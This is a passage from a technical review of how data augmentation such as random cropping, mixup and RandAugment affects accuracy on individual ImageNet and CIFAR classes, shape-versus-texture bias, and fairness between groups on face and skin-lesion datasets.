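The count of classes is the better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes because they had large losses under the original labels, and classes chosen that way would tend to show smaller losses on almost any second measure. The drop from 83 to 37 does not have this problem, because both counts cover all 1,000 classes.

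Barn spiders were the most striking example in the original study, but they are a poor one. In the new experiments, accuracy on them fell from 63% to 47% when the minimum crop was reduced from 70% to 8%. But when several labels were allowed, their accuracy was highest at the strongest setting, because the networks had mostly switched to other labels that the human checkers also accepted.

Whether such a switch matters depends on how the labels are used. If a classifier labels a picture of a graduate "mortarboard" instead of "academic gown", the label is still a plausible description, but someone searching a photo archive for academic gowns will miss the picture.

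### How cropping makes two classes overlap

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the remaining losses with the example of cars and wheels, which are separate classes. Crops of car photographs that show only a wheel keep the label "car", so the network is trained on nearly identical pictures with two different labels. It learns to label some pictures of wheels "car", and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. This can happen even if every crop of a wheel photograph still shows a wheel, because the mislabelled crops come from the car photographs.

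The researchers looked for classes that interfere with each other by tracking which mistakes became more common with stronger cropping. They sorted pairs of classes by how similar their names are in meaning and how often the human checkers accepted both labels for the same photograph. In the table, the overlap is the number of photographs with both labels divided by the number with at least one. The last column shows how much more often the networks mistook the first class for the second at the standard crop setting than at the setting where this mistake was rarest.

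| Kind of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Overlap in labels | Increase in the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained (similar but distinct things) | 53% | Frying pan taken for wok | 5% | 3.4 points |
| Co-occurring (different things often seen together) | 21% | Academic gown taken for mortarboard | 50% | 18.4 points |
| Ambiguous (practically the same thing) | 16% | "Sunglass" taken for "sunglasses" | 81% | 13.0 points |
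| Unrelated | 10% | Bath towel taken for pillow | 0% | 4.4 points |

The shares cover only the worst-affected classes and leave out animals, because earlier studies found many wrong labels on the animal photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is also approximate, because measures of word similarity are imprecise and the improved labels still contain errors.

Ambiguous pairs do the least harm. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate ImageNet classes, but nobody could reliably tell their photographs apart. Networks still do better than chance because they learn accidental differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected. Changing the crop strength changes which of the two labels the network predicts more often, so accuracy rises for one class and falls for the other. Unrelated pairs are the rarest and most worrying, because cropping causes real mistakes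 on images whose labels were not in doubt. For example, close crops of a bath towel and a pillow can both show only soft white cloth.

The overlap between two classes doesn't always predict which one will lose accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that stronger cropping made networks label more gowns as mortarboards, and fewer mortarboards as gowns. Yet they suggest that crops of graduates showing only the cap would teach a network the opposite error, answering "academic gown" when it sees a mortarboard. They note that some shifts have an intuitive explanation while others depend on statistical differences in the training data, such as unequal numbers of pictures.

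Some evidence suggests that classes with fewer training pictures lose accuracy more often. In ImageNet, 104 classes have fewer than the usual 1,300 training pictures, and 21% of them were among the worst-affected classes. If "worst-affected" means the 50 largest losses under each way of scoring, at most 10% of all classes qualify, so these smaller classes were at least twice as likely to qualify as the average class. With stronger cropping, average accuracy on the 104 classes fell by 0.6 points, while accuracy on the whole dataset rose. But nobody varied class size alone, so something else about these classes could be responsible.

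### Which classes to protect from cropping

Balestriero and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by not cropping pictures of the classes that lose accuracy, but those classes lost about as much as before. They suspected that cropping most of the dataset regularises the whole network, so leaving 1% to 5% of the classes uncropped changes very little.

If overlap between classes causes the losses, exempting the harmed class from augmentation is the wrong remedy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a training set has 1,000 pictures of cars and 1,000 of wheels. In one pass through the data, strong cropping produces 300 close-ups of spokes and tyres from the car pictures and 500 from the wheel pictures. A network that cannot tell these close-ups apart should answer "wheel". If the engineer stops cropping the wheel pictures, only 100 of them are close-ups, and the network should answer "car"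 because 300 close-ups now come from car pictures. If the engineer instead crops the car pictures less, so that they supply only 50 close-ups, the wheel pictures still supply 500 and the network should answer "wheel".

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes, such as "car" in the example, whose labels networks wrongly gave to many more pictures as cropping got stronger. For each of these classes, they chose the crop strength that produced the fewest mistakes, counting both pictures wrongly given that label and pictures of that class that the network missed. All other classes kept the standard minimum of 8%. The researchers then trained networks from scratch under several policies and compared accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes and on the other 950.

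| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (8%) | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class (60%) | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No random crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 10 classes that absorb errors | 76.7% | 55.0% | 77.8% |
| Milder for 30 classes that absorb errors | 76.7% | 55.5% | 77.8% |
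| Milder for 50 classes that absorb errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Sparing the harmed classes from heavy cropping lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points, while easing the cropping of 50 classes they were mistaken for raised it by 2.4. This is good evidence for the overlap explanation. If cropping hurt these classes mainly by regularising the whole network, changing the policy for 5% of the classes should have made little difference in either direction.

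Overlap with those 50 classes is probably only part of the explanation, though. Mild cropping for every class raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 5.2 points, so the targeted policy recovered slightly less than half of the loss. Across the 50,000 test photographs, the targeted policy led the networks to classify about 60 more correctly in the harmed classes but about 110 fewer in the others. Many people would accept that exchange. The gain in the harmed classes may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the classes and their crop strengths using the same test photographs they used to report the results.

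The correction has to happen during the main training run. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a finished network for five more passes with milder cropping for ten classes, accuracy on the harmed classes fell from 53.9% to 53.4%. They suspect the network had already memorised the training images.

### Giving the weakest classes more weight

Another approach leaves the augmentation alone and changes how much each class counts in the loss. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, describe training as a game between two players. One player adjusts the network to raise a weighted average of the class accuracies. The other sets the weights and tries to make that average as low as possible, which it does by putting more weight on the classes with low accuracy. After each pass through the data, the program changes the weight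 w of every class according to its training accuracy v:

w ← w × exp(−τ × v)

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constant τ controls how quickly they change. If two classes each start with a weight of 0.5 and have accuracies of 90% and 60%, then with τ = 1 their new weights are about 0.43 and 0.57.

The method resembles group DRO, with classes in place of groups, but it limits how much weight the worst class can get. When Jiang and colleagues put all the weight on the worst class, performance on the others suffered, a different class became the worst, and training never stabilised. They therefore gave every class at least half the weight it would have under equal weighting.

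They trained ResNet-50 networks with a range of crop strengths on several datasets, including Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives results averaged over the crop strengths. Its first column of results shows how cropping changed the gap between the best and worst classes under ordinary training.

| Dataset | Change in gap from cropping, ordinary training | Worst tenth of classes, ordinary | Worst tenth of classes, two-player | Average, ordinary | Average, two-player |
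|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.0 points | 84.4% | 85.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.5 points | 53.6% | 56.4% | 75.2% | 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.5 points | 81.0% | 82.5% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet | +0.6 points | 53.8% | 54.8% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | −3.0 points | 35.9% | 36.7% | 70.3% | 69.6% |

The two-player method helped the weakest classes on every dataset, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where the average rose too. On ImageNet, the worst tenth of classes gained only 0.8 points while the average fell by 0.7. That gain shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers accepted several labels per photograph.

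On the four smaller datasets, cropping widened the gap by a point or less, which is within the variation between crop strengths. Surprisingly, it narrowed the gap by 3 points on ImageNet, where the worry about cropping began. This doesn't contradict Balestriero and colleagues, because the gap depends only on the classes at the two ends of the ranking, and cropping can help the weakest classes while hurting others that were doing reasonably well. Accuracy on barn spiders, for example, fell to 46%, which is still well above the average for the worst tenth of classes. Cropping therefore makes ImageNet classifiers look fairer if we measure only the gap, and less fair if we look only for classes that lose accuracy.

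Jiang and colleagues argue that augmentation alone does not cause unequal class accuracies, because ordinary training rewards high average accuracy even if accuracy differs widely between classes. The data support this, since the gaps between classes were about as large without cropping as with it.

### Blending pictures

Unlike cropping, mixup changes the label along with the picture, but it can still lower accuracy in some classes. In *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) tested mixup and two related methods: CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, and PuzzleMix, which combines the most informative regions of both. On CIFAR-100, mixup raised the average accuracy of a 50-layer network from 78.9% to 80.4%. Accuracy rose in 76 classes and fell in 24, with changes ranging from a gain of 7.3 points for beetles to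 a loss of 6.7 points for dolphins.

On ImageNet, accuracy fell in 332 classes with mixup and in 225 with CutMix, although both raised the average. These counts are not comparable with the 4.4% of classes that cropping harmed, because Lee and colleagues counted every class whose accuracy, averaged over five networks, fell at all. A class that mixup did not affect would still show a small fall about half the time. The classes whose accuracy fell lost about 2 points on average, or one test photograph in 50.

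There is better evidence that some of these losses are real. Lee and colleagues showed blended pictures to a network already trained on ImageNet and measured how quickly it stopped recognising the original object as the blend got stronger. It usually stopped sooner for classes that mixup harmed than for classes that it helped. Mixup probably harms these classes because it divides the label in proportion to the blend, while the visible evidence for a class may shrink at a different rate. A picture that is 60% dolphin gets a 60% dolphin label even if the dolphin is no longer visible against the other image.

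The proposed remedy, DropMix, leaves a random share of the training data unblended. On ImageNet, leaving 10% unblended cut the number of classes that lost accuracy from 332 to 316 for mixup and from 225 to 187 for CutMix, and raised average accuracy by nearly 0.2 points for each. The effect was larger on CIFAR-100. In one small network trained with CutMix, the number of classes that lost accuracy fell from 21 to 12, the average accuracy loss among those classes shrank from 7.4 points to 2.6, and overall average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.7%.

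In these experiments, the methods with higher average accuracy mostly treated classes more evenly. On CIFAR-100, PuzzleMix had the highest average accuracy of the three methods in every network and harmed the fewest classes, while mixup had the lowest average and harmed the most. An augmentation that preserves more of the evidence for a label can therefore achieve higher average accuracy while harming fewer classes. However, PuzzleMix needs extra computation to find the informative regions, and DropMix improved it less consistently than it improved the other two methods.

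### Other datasets and vision transformers

Kirichenko and colleagues found smaller versions of the same pattern with other augmentations. RandAugment raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points in a minority of classes. Colour jitter raised ResNet-50's average accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the classes the model confused often differed in colour or texture. On a dataset of flower photographs, cropping raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered it for some kinds of flower.

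Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, tested cropping on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To save computing time, they trained 112 networks, four at each of 28 crop strengths, rather than the 1,860 needed for a sweep as fine as the original. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on coats started to fall from 86% when the crops removed 10% of each side, and was close to zero at 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when the crops removed 36%. A sandal can be recognised from a fragment, but a piece of a coat could come from a shirt or a dress.

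The collapse is much larger than any on ImageNet, and the method explains at least part of it. Angelakis and Rass cropped every training picture to the same size, so at the stronger settings the networks were tested on whole garments but never trained on one. In the ImageNet sweep, the minimum crop size shrank, but training still included larger crops. Average accuracy also collapsed. On CIFAR-10, it peaked at 76.4% when the crops removed 10% of each side and eventually fell to about 21%. An engineer would notice that drop and choose a milder setting. The experiments show that classes differ in how much cropping they tolerate, but they provide little evidence about losses that a good average would hide.

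The type of network makes some difference. Balestriero and colleagues found that each class became unrecognisable at roughly the same amount of cropping for six older convolutional networks, so averaging the predictions of several such networks would not solve the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a Swin transformer, which compares image patches within small windows, tolerated more cropping than ResNet-50. Its accuracy on coats started to fall steeply when the crops removed 30% of each side, compared with 23% for ResNet-50, and its accuracy on dresses at 47%, compared with 40%. Its best average accuracy was slightly lower than ResNet-50's.

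However, when Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, stronger cropping hurt much the same classes as in ResNet-50. Their remedy, milder cropping for ten error-absorbing classes, also worked on the transformer, raising accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. These results seem to conflict with the significance test, in which cropping harmed only 1% of classes in a transformer, but the two studies used different baselines. The test compared strong cropping with none, and a transformer may gain so much from cropping that nearly every class improves. Kirichenko and colleagues compared strong cropping with the best setting for each class, so a class could count as harmed even if it did better than with no cropping.

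### From classes to groups of people

None of these experiments measured accuracy for different groups of people within a class, and it can't be inferred from the accuracy of the whole class. Suppose half the pictures in a class show women and half show men, and stronger cropping lowers accuracy on the class from 80% to 70%. Accuracy may have dropped to 70% for both sexes, or it may have stayed at 80% for men and dropped to 60% for women. Class accuracy is the same in both cases, but equalised odds would distinguish them because it compares groups among pictures with the same true label. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the usual criteria for fairness between groups no longer apply when the aim is to treat the classes themselves fairly.

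The cause of the losses may not apply to groups of people either. Cars and wheels interfere with each other because the network has to choose between their labels. In a dataset of faces labelled "smiling" or "not smiling", men and women share the same two labels, so the network doesn't have to choose between the sexes. Cropping would widen the accuracy gap between them only if it made smiling harder to tell from not smiling for one sex than for the other. This could happen if, for example, beards hide part of the mouth and a small crop shows little else.

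The link to social bias is closest when the classes are kinds of people. Jiang and colleagues found that CIFAR-100's "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" classes were all among the least accurate under every training method they compared. In Angelakis and Rass's experiments without mirror images, accuracy was highest for boys when the crops removed 6% of each side, for girls and men at 20%, and for women at 26%. If these differences are real, any single crop setting would favour some of these classes over others. But the best accuracies were only between 26% and 37%, and each setting was tested with four networks, so the positions of the peaks could easily be due to chance.

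Classes can also stand in for groups when the objects in them look different from one country to another. Kirichenko and colleagues cite 2023 work by Richards and colleagues, who found that differences between regions of the world can grow as average accuracy on ImageNet improves. That work covers progress in general and does not isolate the effect of augmentation. To isolate it, researchers could adapt a check that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend for classes, which is to train a second network with milder augmentation and compare the two networks' missed and wrongly assigned labels. Doing this for groups would require test pictures with a record of who or where they show.

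## Which visual cues augmentation makes a classifier use

Accuracy figures show which classes an augmentation hurts, but not which parts of the picture the network relies on. Several teams have directly tested reliance on cues such as an object's background, outline or surface texture. They found that random resized crops can make a network rely more on backgrounds and textures, while random changes of colour, blur and noise usually make it rely less on texture. Some of the tests have flaws that make their results hard to interpret.

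### How cropping can teach a network the background

A training set with 17 kinds of animal might include a photograph of a spider in its web. Without cropping, the spider is visible every time the picture is used, so a network that recognises spiders gains little by also learning about webs. A random resized crop may select a corner that contains only web. The training program enlarges this corner, keeps the label "spider" and penalises the network for any other answer.

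The usual penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the network doesn't use webs, it can do no better on this crop than treat all 17 classes as about equally likely, which gives a penalty of log 17, or about 2.8. If it has learned that webs go with spiders, the penalty is close to zero. If 15% of the crops from spider pictures show only web, learning the web lowers the average penalty on spider pictures by about 0.4, which is a lot for a network that already recognises whole spiders. The same network may later label a beetle caught in a web as a spider. Ordinary test accuracy won't reveal the problem, because webs go with spiders in the test pictures too.

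Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, found this effect in real networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Living17, a set of ImageNet photographs of animals, with and without mirror images and standard random crops. Augmentation raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. The researchers had no prior theory about webs, and found the cue in four steps:

1. They trained many networks on random subsets of the training images. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the networks' performance on it from which training images were in the subset. The weights in the formula measure how much each training image matters for that test image.
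2. They did this for both training methods, then removed from the weights under augmentation whatever pointed in the same direction as the weights without it.
3. They searched the remainder for patterns shared by many test images, and picked out the images that fitted each pattern best.
4. They looked for a feature these images had in common, added it to other test images and measured how the predictions changed.

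One pattern led to spiders on webs and another to salamanders with yellow polka dots. Overlaying a faint web on test images raised the average probability of "spider" by 11 percentage points in the augmented networks and by 1 point in the others, though elsewhere the paper gives 13 or 15 instead of 11. Overlaying polka dots raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points in the augmented networks and by 2 points in the others.

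The last step is good evidence because the researchers changed only the suspected cue. But they searched for the largest differences, so two examples don't establish that augmentation increases reliance on spurious cues in general. The search also found patterns of training images that mainly influenced the networks trained without augmentation.

A second comparison in the paper shows that higher accuracy can go with less reliance on a simple cue. Training with larger steps and smaller batches raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 93%. Adding a small patch of two rectangles to a picture raised the probability of "truck" by 2 percentage points in the more accurate networks, compared with 7 in the less accurate ones.

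### What a network has learned and what it uses

Hiding part of an image could have the same effect as cropping it. Random Erasing blanks out a random rectangle. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) suspected in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that, on Waterbirds, this rectangle covers the whole bird more often than the whole background because the birds are small. That would encourage the network to learn the background.

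They checked this with a method introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. The method gives a trained network a new final layer, as Springer and colleagues' test of sharpness-aware training did. Here the new layer is fitted on held-out images in which label and cue are unrelated. Worst-group accuracy then measures how much information about the bird the network has extracted, whether or not the original final layer used it. Fitting another final layer to predict the background measures what the network has learned about the background.

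Random Erasing made the bird harder to recover. The new layer recovered the background with a worst-group accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 91.4% without augmentation. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the explanation is still a conjecture. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, gave the best results on all four image datasets in the study. Mixup lowered worst-group accuracy on satellite images from 42% to 30%, perhaps because such detailed images are too hard to learn from once blended.

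Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay. On CelebA's blond-hair task, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best. After they retrained the final layer, the same network had the highest. Weight decay therefore reduced the final layer's reliance on gender without improving what the network learned about hair.

### Shape against texture

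Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on images in which shape and texture belong to different classes. Geirhos and colleagues had made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. If a picture has the outline of a knife and the skin of an elephant, the answer "knife" follows the shape and "elephant" follows the texture. Shape bias is

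shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

and leaves out answers that match neither.

Training ResNet-50 on random crops instead of centre crops reduced its shape bias from 28.4% to 19.5% and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 76.6%. Three other networks changed in the same direction. Hermann and colleagues suggest that a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves its texture visible, which makes texture the more reliable cue.

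Altering the colours or the fine detail had the opposite effect. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as the researchers added one change after another. The last column gives accuracy on hand-drawn sketches, which have little texture.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
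| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + colour, blur and noise applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion and blur increased shape bias without lowering accuracy, while milder crops lowered accuracy by over 2 points. An engineer who chose augmentations by average accuracy would therefore keep the small crops that strengthen reliance on texture. In a separate test on 16 broad classes, higher weight decay and larger training steps were each associated with more shape bias.

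### Sorting test photographs by what is unusual about them

Instead of making artificial images, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of its class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as pose, size, lighting or background. For each factor, the researchers computed

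error ratio = error rate on photographs with that factor / error rate on all photographs

and tracked it as they strengthened one augmentation at a time on ResNet-50.

Stronger cropping lowered the error ratio for unusual poses, partly visible objects and unusual patterns, but raised it for small objects and for unusual subtypes of a class, such as a minivan among cars. Colour jitter lowered the ratio for unusual colours and lighting, and blur lowered it for unusual textures and subtypes, but both raised it for unusual poses. The researchers show the effect sizes only in a graph, and their description is inconsistent about whether cropping helped or hurt with unusual backgrounds.

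The error ratio for a type of photograph can rise even when the network makes fewer mistakes on it. Suppose an augmentation cuts the overall error rate from 30% to 24%, and the error rate on small objects from 36% to 31%. The error ratio for small objects then rises from 1.20 to 1.29. The effects of augmentation came on top of a pattern that most networks shared. Across 2,200 models, unusual textures, unusual subtypes and partly hidden objects caused the most trouble, whatever the design or training method.

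In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) sorted the 20,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into eight groups by background colour, seven for the main colours and one for pictures that fitted none of them. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of accuracy between the groups within each class, averaged over the classes. Cutout blanks out part of a picture, and AutoAugment applies combinations of simple alterations chosen by an automated search.

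| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 spread | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.2% | 2.24 points | 78.5% | 12.24 points |
| Mixup | 96.0% | 2.17 | 77.9% | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.9% | 1.91 | 78.2% | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.2% | 1.91 | 78.9% | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.8% | 2.11 | 78.6% | 11.74 |

Every augmentation raised accuracy and narrowed the spread on CIFAR-10, but Cutout and CutMix widened the spread slightly on CIFAR-100. Much of the spread is due to chance. A CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test pictures, or about 12 per colour group. Even if background colour had no effect, the formula would give a spread of roughly 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. The small differences on CIFAR-100 are therefore weak evidence of how much a classifier relies on backgrounds. Chiu and colleagues' own augmentation uses a generative model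 to change a picture's overall style while keeping the object. Its best versions reduced the spread to 1.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.23 on CIFAR-100.

Augmentation can also make a planted cue harder to learn. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) describes a test on pictures of cats and dogs in which the position of an added mark hinted at the class. Augmentations that moved the mark had this effect, and could improve test accuracy.

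### Artefacts in the shape and texture tests

Critics have questioned whether the style-transfer images separate shape from texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that adding texture also adds colours and pieces of outline. The texture fills the background as well as the object, so a network receives more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class.

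Researchers removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt local shape, they cut each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving edges.

| Cue removed or reduced | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
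| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training, with stronger augmentation and regularisation and a longer schedule, reduces this reliance. But their comparison between cues is uneven, because by their own measurements shuffling destroyed over 80% of the shape information, while smoothing removed only about half of the texture. Modern training also changed several things at once, so the reduction can't be attributed to augmentation alone.

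Shuffling also creates artefacts. Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022), in *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 tended to label shuffled pictures "truck", apparently because the edges between the pieces resemble the straight lines of a truck. Networks trained with CutMix, which pastes rectangles into pictures, made this kind of error much less often. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a CutMix network classified 42.3% of shuffled pictures correctly, compared with 13.5% for an ordinary network. Yet both chose the correct shape in about 10.5% of the style-transfer images. An augmentation can therefore make a network look less dependent on shape just by getting it used to artificial edges. This may also explain part of the improvement from 28% to 62%.

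Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape-bias ratio because a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a test from 6,000 images that each show either a clear shape or a clear texture, and scored the two separately. For each image, a network gets 1 point if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

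Kim and colleagues compared 32 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. Augmentations that mix pictures or mask parts of them increased the use of both shape and texture, and more accurate networks tended to use both cues more. On the new test, the baseline network, which used only random crops, showed no strong preference for texture. Texture made up 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the style-transfer images. However, Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected, such as more reliance on shape after shape-focused training, so its agreement with those expectations is weak evidence about what such training does.

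Hermann and colleagues' finding about crops withstands some of this criticism. Random crops increased ResNet-50's texture answers from 41.1% to 48.4% of the images and reduced its shape answers from 16.3% to 11.7%, so the change doesn't come from the ratio alone. Milder crops also slightly improved accuracy on sketches, a test that involves no style transfer. The evidence that small crops push networks towards texture is stronger than the evidence that networks prefer texture overall.

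More shape bias is not a reliable sign of a better classifier either. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) measured the shape bias of 48 ResNet-50 networks on the style-transfer images and found that those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila, 2024) compared 39 augmentations and found that increasing shape bias did not necessarily improve accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images.

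### When a cue belongs to a group of people

An augmentation affects a group of people when it strengthens or removes a cue tied to that group. In CelebA, 94% of the portraits labelled "blond" show women, far more than women's share of the whole dataset. A small crop may show a woman's eyes and mouth but none of her hair, and still have the label "blond". On such crops, the network can lower its loss by predicting "blond" more often for female faces. It would then be more likely to mislabel blond men.

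Strong colour jitter could do similar harm by making hair colour unreliable while leaving the person's gender easy to recognise. Izmailov and colleagues found little difference on CelebA between standard crops and no augmentation, but they tested the models after retraining the final layer, so their result doesn't show how much the original classifier relied on gender.

The same augmentation can help a group when it removes the spurious cue instead. Suppose one hospital's microscope gives its slides a pink tint, and most of its patients belong to one ethnic group and have the disease. Colour jitter would discourage the network from using the tint to diagnose disease, but it might also hide colours that doctors need. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour reduced accuracy substantially on most of the medical datasets they tested, but only slightly on everyday photographs.

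## Results on face and medical images

Generalisation techniques have had smaller effects on photographs of faces and skin than on datasets with planted links, such as the one between trucks and grey pictures. Planted links are stronger and simpler than most links between a label and a group of people. On the face and skin photographs, most reported changes in the gap between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. The best-supported result is that RandAugment raised or maintained accuracy for the worse-off group on all seven datasets in the largest study. Mixup helped that group on some datasets and hurt it on others.

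### Adding the techniques on celebrity portraits

Hassanpour and colleagues followed their experiments on colour with a test on CelebA. Each portrait in CelebA has labels for the person's sex and 39 other attributes, such as "smiling" and "bald". Of these 39, 21 are more common in women and 18 in men, and on average 80% of the people with an attribute belong to the sex that has it more often. The researchers kept the 34 attributes with enough validation and test images, and trained the same pretrained 28-layer network they had used on CIFAR-100S to predict them.

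They scored the predictions by average precision, which is high when images with an attribute get higher scores than images without it. They weighted the images so that women and men counted equally. If 800 images of women and 200 images of men have an attribute, each image of a woman counts 0.625 times and each image of a man counts 2.5 times, so each group totals 500. The bias score is women's share of the images that the classifier marks as having the attribute, minus their share of the images that actually have it.

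| Training | Average precision | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, baseline | 74.3 | 0.011 |
| Ordinary, with the techniques | 77.8 | 0.019 |
| Private, baseline | 54.6 | 0.013 |
| Private, with the techniques | 66.1 | 0.024 |

Precision and bias both rose, as they had on CIFAR-10S, but the rise in bias was small. For an attribute where 80% of the true cases are women, the rise would be like women's share of the predicted cases going from 81.1% to 81.9%. Hassanpour and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs, so the change might be due to chance.

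This bias score also has weaknesses that add to the doubt. Exaggerated links for women and for men can cancel out in the average, and the score can change just because the classifier has become more or less confident.

The experiment also left out the techniques that matter most for this question. The list of settings for CelebA gives no value for the 16 altered copies per picture, the only data augmentation in the sequence, so the researchers appear to have dropped it. The sequence never included weight decay or dropout. The result therefore applies only to normalisation, batch size, weight standardisation, parameter averaging and sharpness-aware training, and is weak evidence that together they amplify bias slightly.

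Average precision was lower in a private model that used the techniques than in the ordinary baseline, by 9.0 points on attributes where at least 80% of cases belonged to one sex and by 7.4 points on the rest. The privacy noise may explain this difference, so the breakdown by attribute does not further separate its effect from that of the techniques.

### Seven datasets and a tuned baseline

Tan and colleagues published a much larger test in February 2026. It compared ordinary training with methods for reducing bias, including RandAugment and mixup, and used more than 10,000 hours of GPU time.

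| Dataset | Images | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Women and men |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Sex | White and non-white people |
| FairFace | 100,000 | One of seven ethnicities | Women and men |
| Facet | 30,000 | Whether a face is visible | Women and men |
| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion | Younger and older people, split at 60 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition | Lighter and darker skin |
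| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Waterbird or landbird | Water and land backgrounds |

About 86% of the images in the two skin datasets are benign, so a classifier that labelled every image benign would be about 86% accurate. Tan and colleagues therefore used the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, and it is 50% for a classifier that guesses at random.

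Every classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and ordinary training used only mirror images for augmentation. The researchers tried 100 to 200 combinations of settings, such as step size and weight decay, for each method on each dataset. This tuning matters because almost any technique can look good compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

They then had to choose one model from each search. Choosing by average accuracy favours the larger group, so for ordinary training they used a different rule. They noted the best accuracy that any candidate had reached in each group, and chose the model closest to that ideal pair:

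distance = √((best A − accuracy A)² + (best B − accuracy B)²)

Suppose group A supplies 80% of the images, and the best accuracies are 90% for A and 85% for B. A model with accuracies of 90% and 78% has an average of 87.6% and a distance of 7 from the best accuracies. A model with 87% and 84% has an average of 86.4% and a distance of about 3.2. The first model has the higher average accuracy, but Tan and colleagues' rule would choose the second because its distance is smaller.

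They compared every other method's candidates with this baseline on validation images. If any candidates were better for both groups, they took the one with the smallest gap. If none were, they looked for a model that helped the worse-off group at the other's expense. Failing that, they took the model closest to the baseline among those that hurt both groups.

This procedure gives the other methods an advantage, because each has many chances to beat the baseline in both groups. A separate set of test images shows how much of that success was luck. One method, which retrains the final layer on balanced data, beat the baseline for both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets. By the researchers' count, RandAugment beat the baseline for both groups on all seven validation sets and all seven test sets.

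### RandAugment helped the worse-off group

Tan and colleagues removed colour changes from RandAugment because they could alter skin tone, which defined the groups in one dataset. Their results therefore apply to the remaining operations, such as rotating and shifting the image. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary training, then the one for RandAugment. The first two columns of results are for models chosen by the selection rules just described, and the last two are for models chosen by average accuracy. The skin datasets use AUC instead of accuracy.

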